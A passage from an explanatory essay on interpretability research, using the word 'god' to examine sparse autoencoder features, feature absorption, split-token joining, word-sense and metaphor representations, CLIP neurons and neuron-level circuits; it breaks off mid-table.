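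Automated labels for the same feature can contradict each other. One language model labeled the Llama feature "God", and a second described it as active on the token "God" and its possessive. A third, GPT-4o mini, wrote that it responds to "financial issues and the impacts of budgetary decisions". The third label is almost certainly wrong, given the tokens that the feature promotes, but a researcher who had only that label would not find the feature by searching for "God". The three labels that Neuronpedia shows for a feature in Gemma 2 2B roughly agree that it concerns God or deities, and the tokens it promotes, including "Allah" and "Almighty", fit those labels. Anyone who counts god features by their labels will miss some and include others by mistake.

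### How a narrow feature can silence a broad one

Splitting is harmless if the narrow features together cover everything the broad one did. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had separate features for words that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". A researcher who wants every word that starts with the letter can use both features.

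They also found a more troublesome kind of splitting, feature absorption, in which the broad feature stays in the dictionary but doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover. One feature in layer 3 of the same model is active on most words that start with "S" but not on "short", although the model can spell the word. A feature for the word "short" is active instead.

The researchers then checked where the model gets the first letter of "short". They compared both features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main feature, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component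 from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore absorbed part of the main feature's function.

The penalty on total activation explains why. Suppose, purely as a hypothetical case, that a model represents any deity with a direction g and whatever is particular to Zeus with a direction z. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. A text about God then gives the activations g, and a text about Zeus gives g + z. An autoencoder can copy the Zeus text in two ways:

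| Solution | Features active on Zeus | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Deity (1) and Zeus (1) | 0 | 2λ |
| Absorbed | Zeus only (1.41) | 0 | 1.41λ |

In the absorbed solution, the Zeus feature's direction is halfway between g and z, so it already includes the information that Zeus is a god. The deity feature has to stay inactive for Zeus, or the copy would include that information twice. The encoder weights g − z achieve this by giving a score of 1 for God and 0 for Zeus. Both solutions copy the text perfectly, but training favors the absorbed one because it has the lower penalty.

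A researcher who tested this deity feature would find it active on God and perhaps on dozens of minor gods, but inactive on Zeus. The model would still classify Zeus as a god, and not as an atypical one, but the researcher could easily conclude otherwise from this feature alone. Such gaps would tend to affect the most familiar gods, because the gods that texts mention most often are the most likely to have their own features.

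Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a small autoencoder with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another, as Zeus occurs only with deity, but the two unrelated features were unaffected. They then found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the broad feature does not activate at all and a single narrow feature clearly activates in its place.

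How selective a feature appears also depends on how many features the autoencoder may use per token. Dictionaries with few active features per token tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, and dictionaries with many had the reverse. No dictionary classified first letters as well as the probe did. Depending on this setting, the same model could appear to have a god feature that rarely responds to anything else but misses many mentions of god, or one that catches most mentions but also responds to other concepts.

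### Whether any dictionary has the right units

If "true features" exist, a dictionary of the right size should contain all of them and nothing else. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be broken into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they moved features between dictionaries for GPT-2 small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary reduced a smaller one's error in reconstructing the model's activations, the feature held information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information, so it was counted twice. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features had no close counterpart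 in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Because small dictionaries can leave out information altogether, a dictionary without a god feature wouldn't show that the model has no concept of god.

To test whether features can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 features and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with "E". These components closely resembled features from ordinary small dictionaries. Given the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

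The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so a large part of "Einstein" may not reduce to these components. Still, many features in the larger dictionary are at least partly combinations of simpler ones, which the penalty also explains. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary can cover three colors and three shapes with six features, two of which are active on a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one has to be active.

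The number of features that respond to gods depends on the size of the dictionary. A model might represent three kinds of being (deity, hero and monster) from three traditions (Greek, Norse and Japanese). A six-feature dictionary, with one feature for each kind and each tradition, has a single deity feature, and Godzilla activates "monster" and "Japanese". A nine-feature dictionary, with one feature for each combination, has three deity features, and Godzilla activates only "Japanese monster", as do other Japanese monsters. Both dictionaries reconstruct the same model's activations perfectly.

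Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Runs that differ only in their starting weights

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features from the same model. Besides their comparison on Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 features and the same data in the same order. They matched features one to one between runs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared only if its encoder weights and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

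Two runs shared 42% of their features. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the agreement. Larger dictionaries agreed less with each other, which does not fit well with the conjecture about true features, because larger dictionaries should come closer to those features.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The unstable features in their GPT-2 dictionaries rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, any two arrows on a flat sheet of paper can be combined to reach every point on it if they lie along different lines, so many different pairs work equally well. To test the idea, they built artificial data from 100 known features, with 80 pointing in all directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered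 the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Suppose the differences between Zeus, Odin and Thor lie in such a region. One run might divide the three by tradition, with Zeus as Greek and the other two as Norse. Another might divide them by role, with Zeus and Thor as gods of thunder and Zeus and Odin as rulers of the gods. If both rebuild the activations equally well, the autoencoder's loss does not favor either.

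This kind of instability affects only a minority of features. With more training, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell, then leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

One response to these problems is to train several levels of detail together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with a design named after Russian nesting dolls. The researchers choose a series of sizes, such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 features, and the smaller dictionaries are the first parts of the larger ones. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives the formula for the copy that each size m must produce by itself:

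x′(m) = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The first features have to produce a usable copy without the later ones, so training pushes them toward broad concepts and the later features capture the details.

The Zeus example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the deity feature is in the smallest dictionary and the Zeus feature is in a larger one. The smallest dictionary's squared error on Zeus is 1 if the deity feature is active and 2 if it is inactive, because the dictionary then reconstructs none of g + z. With a λ of 0.1, absorption would reduce the penalty by about 0.06 but increase the error by 1, so the deity feature stays active.

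According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these dictionaries tend to be among the best at detecting and removing concepts, and they don't get worse as they grow. However, the design doesn't guarantee that two runs will find the same features. Researchers still choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, so they decide in advance how many levels of detail there are.

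In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in language. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including the Matryoshka design, recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

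The test is somewhat unfair to the Matryoshka design, because the artificial features were independent and included no broad concepts with narrower ones beneath them. But it does show that a dictionary can reproduce activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong. The results were worst for rare features, which makes it less likely that a dictionary will have a separate feature for each minor god.

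### Features from random networks

An even harsher test is to compare trained transformers with random ones, which have learned nothing. As part of this comparison, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. A late-layer feature that is active only on the token "God" is therefore weak evidence of a concept, but one that is also active on "Allah" and "the Almighty" is harder to explain without training.

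Whether features reappear across training runs distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than the features' labels do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well. Even when a god feature has a convincing label, it is therefore useful to repeat the training and check whether the feature reappears.

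Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained everything else. In another, they fixed the encoder, and in a third, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. On real activations, these constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing the model's behavior.

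The third version is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. The results show that good scores on the usual tests can't establish that a dictionary has found the model's own units, but they don't show that trained features are meaningless.

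### Better and worse groupings

A model may therefore have a definite number of units for "god" only relative to a particular dictionary. For the same activations, the count can change with the dictionary's size, the number of features allowed to be active at once and, for finer distinctions, the dictionary's random starting weights.

A defender of features can accept all of this and still argue that some groupings are better than others for predicting and controlling a model. Some of the evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that removing stable features, the groupings that keep reappearing, damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio to compensate for how rarely unstable features are active.

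Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries with the model's original units in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They measured how much each unit's activations differed between labeled categories of text, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). In Gemma 2 2B, the average on a collection of texts in 14 categories was 0.405 for the original units, 0.621 for a dictionary of about 16,000 features and 0.680 for one of about 65,000. The ranking was the same on the other four collections, although for emotions the larger dictionary scored only slightly higher than the smaller one (0.446 compared with 0.431).

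The score may be inflated for large dictionaries, because a unit automatically gets a 1 if it is active for only one category, which is more likely when features are rarely active. The researchers chose the categories, so the score measures how well units match human distinctions, not whether the model uses them.

The more persuasive evidence comes from interventions meant to make the model fail on one category but not the others. One method reduces each activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target category. It worked better on dictionary features than on the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting the relevant units to zero worked better on dictionary features in only 19 of 40. The advantage of a dictionary therefore depends on the intervention as well as on the units.

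For "god", the best grouping of features would depend on the task. To stop GPT-2 from writing "zilla" after "God", a researcher would start with the feature for mentions of God. That feature promotes both "zilla" and "bless", so the researcher would have to check that GPT-2 still writes "bless" where it should. To detect religious discussion, the worship feature would be a better start, and the researcher would have to test it on text about Zeus, Allah and other gods that might have features of their own.

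## How a model separates the spelling "god" from its meaning

Once "zilla" follows "God", a model has enough information to distinguish the monster from the deity. But the vector at "zilla" starts as the model's fixed entry for that token, which would be the same after "Bride". To represent Godzilla there, the model has to bring in information from the previous position.

### Joining "God" and "zilla"

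Models do this for most words that their tokenizers split. In an experiment in *From Tokens to Words*, researchers ran split words through Llama 2 7B, took the vector at each word's last token, and put it into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time. If the vector for "un" + "h" + "appiness" contained only the last piece, the model could at best repeat "appiness".

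Much of the whole-word representation comes from the MLP blocks. The researchers took country names that are normally one token, split them in two and asked Llama 2 for the capitals, and it got 88% right. When they removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs lowered accuracy to 74%.

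*Inside the LLM Word Factory* identifies the steps more precisely by comparing pairs of artificially split words. Llama 2 represents "po" + "or" much like the intact word "poor", but its representation of "err" + "or" does not closely match "error". Both pairs end in "or", so any difference at that token must come from the first piece. The researchers copied the output of one attention block at "or" from the successful "poor" run into the failed "error" run. Across thousands of such pairs, this moved the later representation 53% of the way toward the other word. The block was in the second of 32 layers, and no other single component had as large an effect.

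They also used pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output moved the representation only 1% of the way, while copying the same layer's MLP output moved it 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the first piece, and the MLP block combines it with the second. For "Godzilla", attention would bring information about "God" to the "zilla" position, and the MLP block would combine the two into a representation closer to the monster's.

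The same two steps occurred in all twelve models tested, but the number of layers they took depended on how the model encodes token order. Models like Llama, which give attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text needed five to ten. GPT-2 learns position vectors, so a dictionary for its fifth layer may describe "zilla" before the model has finished joining the tokens.

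A model sometimes fails to join the pieces of a split word. For 22.6% of the split words, Llama 2 didn't reproduce the word from any layer's vector. When researchers divided "advanced" into "advance" + "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet" next, as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". Models probably do join the pieces of a name as common as Godzilla, but *Inside the LLM Word Factory* can't confirm this because its method compares a split word with the intact token, which excludes any word that the tokenizer always splits.

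### Which neurons detect the whole word

The early MLP blocks could have one neuron for each word they assemble. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained simple classifiers to detect a property of the text from the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, the method finds the best single neuron, and larger values of k show how much a few more neurons help. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

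The researchers chose 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each phrase, they looked for a neuron that responds to the full phrase but not to either word in other contexts. The equivalent for Godzilla would be a neuron that responds to "God" followed by "zilla" but not to "God bless" or "Bridezilla".

Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "Covenant"). In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words that begin with "Schönhe". A neuron could therefore separate "Godzilla" from "God bless" and "Bridezilla" and still respond to many things unrelated to Godzilla.

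Combinations of neurons did much better. These invented activations show how:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godzilla | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Social security | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Prime factors | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Star Wars | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Each neuron responds more strongly to some other phrase than to "Godzilla", but only "Godzilla" produces activations that add up to more than 2. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern for "social security" in three real neurons from one layer. The sum of those neurons' activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

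Superposition suits this task well because only one two-token phrase can end at any token. Phrases such as "Godzilla" and "social security" can therefore share neurons with little risk of confusion. The pentagon of five concepts in two neurons, by contrast, failed when certain concepts appeared together. Statistics of the models' weights also suggested that superposition is heaviest in the first quarter of the MLP layers.

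This is some of the best evidence for superposition in real language models, though it doesn't fully answer Cammarata's objection to the car circuit. A researcher can recover the phrase from the sum, but the experiment doesn't show whether later neurons in the model recover it the same way.

In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text. One was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Similarly, a neuron for texts about Japanese cinema could help a model treat the token "God" as the likely start of "Godzilla". Such neurons may matter less in larger models. Switching off one French neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest.

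### What becomes of the first piece

Once the model has represented the whole word, it may no longer need a record of the pieces. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens from the vector at one position. For example, a probe had to identify the previous token, "Star", from the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars". In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of names and split words, even when the probe had to identify that last token itself. Accuracy did not fall this way at other tokens.

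If "Godzilla" follows this pattern, the vector at "zilla" soon loses most of the easily readable evidence that "God" came before it, so a later feature for the letters "god" would have little to respond to at that position.

The spelling can't have disappeared entirely, since Llama 2 could write out whole words from vectors at similar depths. The model probably replaces its record of the pieces with a representation of the word, and can produce the pieces again from that representation when it has to write them. Linear probes would miss spelling information stored in that form.

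Erasure also leaves the vector at a word's first token unchanged. In the sentence "Godzilla attacked Tokyo", a religious feature could therefore be active at "God" throughout the network. A researcher who averaged the feature's activation over the whole sentence would conclude that it responds to Godzilla, even if it was inactive from "zilla" onward.

Feucht and colleagues also used erasure to list the sequences that a model treats as units. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, and 44.9% of these were split words or names. But the list included fewer than 2% of the split words in those articles, so the absence of "Godzilla" from such a list would be very weak evidence that the model doesn't treat it as a unit.

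### When the word stays the same

"Guitar god" poses a different problem, because "god" can be a single token and there is nothing to join. The model has to separate the guitarist from Zeus by context alone. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed this process through three models. They used homonyms, such as "bank", and words with related senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the vectors for the same word in two contexts, where 0 means the vectors point in the same direction. These are typical values for the homonyms:

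| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The vectors for the two uses were farthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, but the model's next-token predictions kept diverging until the end. To check that the late vectors still contained the distinction, the researchers swapped them between contexts. About 95% of the ten most likely next tokens then matched the context that the vector came from. Two uses of "god" could therefore have fairly similar vectors in a late layer and still lead to entirely different continuations.

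Related senses behaved in much the same way as unrelated ones. If this extends to "god", a model would separate a deity from a guitar god by the same process it uses for the two senses of "bank", even though the senses of "god" are more closely related.

There are two problems with treating these distances as differences in meaning. The first is word order. Scott and colleagues give the example pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The text up to and including "bank" is identical, so the activations at "bank" are too. Likewise, the activations at "God" in "Godzilla" can't reflect the "zilla" that follows. A pair can only reveal something about the word itself if the clue comes before the word, as in "guitar god" but not "a god of the guitar".

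The other problem is that the distances may reflect the topic of the sentence as well as the sense of the word. A sentence about rivers differs from one about money in far more than the sense of "bank". As a control, the researchers compared sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances were much smaller, which rules out word position as the main cause but doesn't rule out topic. A better control would compare the same sense in unrelated texts, such as God in a psalm and God in a news report about church finances.

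Other measurements differ on how information about word meaning changes with depth. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarizes 2024 work by Liu and others in which this information peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama 2. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for word senses in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did worse in the middle layers and partly recovered in later ones.

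The Gemma result may differ from Scott and colleagues' because the two tasks were different. The Gemma probe had to choose among the 1,000 most common senses of many words, so it needed to identify the word as well as its sense. Scott and colleagues only compared uses of the same word. A model's middle layers could separate the two senses of "bank" well while making the word itself harder to identify. Measurements by Ait Hou and Hwa give this explanation some support. Their score for the influence of word form on GPT-2's representations fell from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last, though it rose slightly along the way.

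### Whether a phrase is figurative

A model might also represent that "guitar god" is a metaphor. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) compared pairs such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". For each sentence, they gave a model four labeled examples and asked it to label the sentence "literal" or "metaphoric". Copying activations between the two runs showed that the answer depended strongly on the vector at the full stop. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector had the most influence at layer 11 of 32.

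They then found that changing just a 16-dimensional part of the vector in the same model switched the label for about 79% of new examples. A part learned from eight kinds of adjective together worked better than parts learned separately for each kind, such as light, taste or temperature. The model therefore seems to have a fairly general representation of figurative language, spread over several dimensions.

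This representation also influenced the model's own descriptions. When asked what "icy" means for a pavement, Llama wrote "extremely cold and slippery". When the researchers pushed its activations toward the metaphorical side, it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". This push made fewer than half of the literal descriptions metaphorical, and pushing the other way made metaphorical descriptions literal less than 10% of the time.

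The prompts asked for a label, so layer 11 may be where the model prepares its answer, and the model might process an ordinary metaphor elsewhere. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by examining the figurative word, such as "shark" in "The lawyer is a shark". The method follows the word's vector as it changes from layer to layer and measures how wide a range of fast and slow changes it goes through. In all five models, which had 124 million to 20 billion parameters, this range was wider for metaphorical words across several neighboring layers. Literal sentences that were more complex did not have the same effect.

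Neither experiment resolves whether "guitar god" involves the concept of a deity. A representation of "this is a metaphor" fits both Lakoff and Johnson's view and a stored sense for the phrase. To choose between them, researchers would need to measure whether a deity feature is active at "god" in that phrase. The example closest to religion in Li and colleagues' data is "The cake is heaven". They removed idioms from their noun examples, so they might have excluded a stock phrase like "guitar god".

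### Units that respond across words and pictures

A unit for meaning should also respond when the spelling changes completely. Some striking examples come from CLIP, an OpenAI system with one network for images and another for text. Training makes the two networks give similar outputs for a picture and its caption. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines the image network, so the words in its experiments appeared inside the images.

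OpenAI describes a neuron in CLIP that responds to spiders, to the written word "spider" and to Spider-Man, whether in costume or in a drawing. This invariance is impressive, but the neuron isn't selective for Spider-Man. Spider-Man also shares both letters and a theme with spiders, so the neuron doesn't show whether CLIP would group Godzilla with God.

Other neurons in CLIP link concepts through their names. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another responds to angels, the words "Los Angeles" and California on a map, and is about the closest example in the study to a neuron for God and Godzilla. Goh and colleagues suggest that such combinations may be left over from early training, when the network couldn't yet tell the concepts apart. This explanation resembles the recursive generalization that Cammarata, who contributed to the CLIP study, proposed five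 years later.

CLIP also has several neurons for particular religions, which respond to their symbols, buildings and texts. A Jesus neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name. A neuron for surprise responds to "OMG!", so CLIP connects the abbreviation of "oh my God" with its modern use as an expression of surprise. The study doesn't report whether the religious neurons also respond to "OMG!".

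The written word "Allah" activates a neuron in CLIP that also responds to "Islam", "Muslim", "Terrorism" and "Attack". CLIP learned this prejudice from the internet along with the word's meaning. A researcher who tested the neuron only on religious words could easily label it "Islam" and miss the association with terrorism. The name of God in Arabic script would probably not activate the neuron, because the researchers found no case in which CLIP connected words in non-Latin scripts with their meanings.

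The researchers also turned written words into pictures and compared the whole pattern of activations each one produced in CLIP. The words with patterns most similar to that of "Jesus" included "Christ", "God", "Bible", "Gods" and "Gospel". These words look nothing like "Jesus", so spelling can't explain the similarity. An older system trained only on text also placed "Jesus" near "God", but it placed "Satan", "Indra" and "Vishnu" nearby too. CLIP seems to group these words by religion, while the older system grouped them more by the kind of being they name.

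CLIP can mistake a written label for the thing it names, because later parts of the network receive much the same signal from an object and from its written name. CLIP's finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and the symbols "$$$", and OpenAI used such symbols to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. When the word "iPod" was written eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" only 0.2%. A sticker that says "Jesus" could similarly lead CLIP to classify a photograph of a guitar as religious.

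CLIP can also recognize places and people for which it has no dedicated neuron. For example, it often identified photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron. A network could therefore represent God without having a God neuron.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in several languages

Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found it in the largest of three dictionaries, which had about 34 million features and described the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The feature's strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge. According to Anthropic, it is active on discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. Because the feature responds to other languages and to pictures, it can't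 simply be following the English spelling.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature's selectivity is less clear. It also activates weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the label because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. The label can still fit the strong activations if weak ones are much more common. Suppose the feature is strongly active on 100 tokens, all about the bridge, and weakly active on 900, of which 200 are about the bridge. Its precision is 100% for strong activations but 30% overall.

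A God feature could behave the same way, with its strongest activations on God in every language and weaker ones on angels, cathedrals or Zeus. Researchers would have to check the weak activations to see whether they include Godzilla. Templeton and colleagues report that many other features work across languages, but because their dictionaries cover only one layer, they can't show where in Claude features begin to do this.

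A 2025 study by Fierro and colleagues, which Scott and colleagues cite, traced how models recall facts in several languages, layer by layer. One stage transferred between languages and another was specific to each language. "God" and "Dios" could therefore share a representation in some layers and differ in others, especially near the output, where the model has to produce a word in the right language. The early Gemma feature that promotes "God", "Dios" and "Dieu" is consistent with a shared representation, but a test would also need to show that Spanish text activates it.

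### Which god cases models have been shown to separate

None of these experiments ran the full set of god cases through a language model. For most cases, the evidence comes from similar words or from CLIP:

| Case | Closest evidence | Depth | Still to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Godzilla", "godfather" | Language models join most split words | Usually within 3–5 layers, at the last piece | Whether a deity feature is silent after the joining |
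| "A god" and "God" | Uses of other ambiguous words move apart | Mostly middle layers | The two senses of "god" |
| "Guitar god" | Metaphorical and literal sentences separate | Layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B | Whether the deity concept is active |
| "Oh my God" | A surprise neuron in CLIP responds to "OMG!" | Late in the image network | The full phrase in a language model |
| "Allah" | A CLIP neuron groups it with Islam and terrorism | Late in the image network | Whether it shares a unit with "God" |
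| "Dios" | The bridge feature works across languages | Middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | Spanish religious text |
| "The Almighty" | Only its place on lists of promoted tokens | Unknown | Whether the phrase itself activates a deity feature |

The case for separating Godzilla from God is the strongest, because it rests on interventions in many models and most words split into several tokens behave as it predicts. It is still an inference from other words, but a direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could measure a deity feature's activation at the last token of "Godzilla", "Bridezilla" and "Gojira" at every layer, in otherwise identical sentences. A feature that followed the spelling would be more active for "Godzilla" than for the other two. Any such difference should disappear once the model had joined the tokens if the feature followed the meaning instead. The sentences should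 not mention the islanders' worship of the monster, because that should activate even a perfect deity feature.

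## How much meaning a single neuron in a language model carries

The test with "Godzilla", "Bridezilla" and "Gojira" would also work on a single neuron. Neurons have one advantage over features because they are already part of the model, whereas features come from a second network whose size and training affect the result. But in 2023 most interpretability researchers thought single neurons were too hard to understand to be worth testing.

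Some of the evidence for that view came from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-4 texts with a neuron's activation at each token and asked for a short explanation of what activates the neuron. They scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations, with 1 as a perfect score.

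They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, about 1,000 explanations, or one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the project, now says about 1.7% of the neurons are interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats an explanation of a neuron as a claim that the neuron is active on every text that refers to a concept and on no other text. For a neuron labeled "God", it would be an error to activate on "Godzilla" or to stay inactive on "the Almighty". By this standard, even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and there was little evidence that the neurons affected the model's output in the way the explanations implied.

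A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, or only that GPT-4 failed to find one. OpenAI reported that scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, but that human explanations were still better. Scores also improved when the model being explained used a different activation function. So the 1.7% depended partly on the explainer and on that model's design.

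### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can also study neurons without explaining them, by counting how many a model needs for a task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers" and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb, "like", to the incorrect "likes". They then kept only the units that contributed most to this preference and set all the others to their average activations. Their measure of success was

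faithfulness = (P_circuit − P_none) / (P_model − P_none)

P is the size of the preference with only the circuit intact, with no units intact, and in the full model. If these three values were 4.5, 0 and 5, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, averaging only the circuit's units and checking that the preference disappeared.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller at the same quality, even though researchers train autoencoders to describe a model with few active units.

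Earlier comparisons favored features over neurons, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices. First, the comparisons used the MLP block's outputs, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron in the block. Circuits made of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these outputs. Second, the comparisons used a noisy method to estimate how much each unit contributes, which Arora and colleagues replaced with a faster and more accurate one. The 768 numbers from BERT that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied were also outputs rather than neurons, so their interpretability illusion is weaker evidence against neurons than it seems.

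Grammar is a fairly simple task, so the researchers also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer to this question and picked out 23 whose automated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for saying "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the two neurons in the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched most answers from the capital to the state.

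That is a lot of influence for one neuron, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so we can't infer from them how meaningful the other 234 are. The descriptions also fit the groups only loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three that help the model say "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". The end of "Austin" sounds a little like "un" but is spelled differently. If the model represents God the way it represents Dallas, a neuron that helps it answer a question about God might respond mainly to Jesus, or to words that resemble "God".

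### Two jobs in one neuron, by sign

The highest estimate of how many neurons are understandable comes from Cammarata's 2026 essay, which counts each neuron twice. The reason lies in how neurons in recent models work. Instead of one weighted sum of the input, each neuron computes two and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The vector x comes from the residual stream, g and u are the neuron's two sets of weights, and each product measures how far x points in one direction. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, so the first sum acts as a gate. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed output vector, w, to the stream. These are the results for four invented inputs:

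| g · x | u · x | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.3 | 5.3w |
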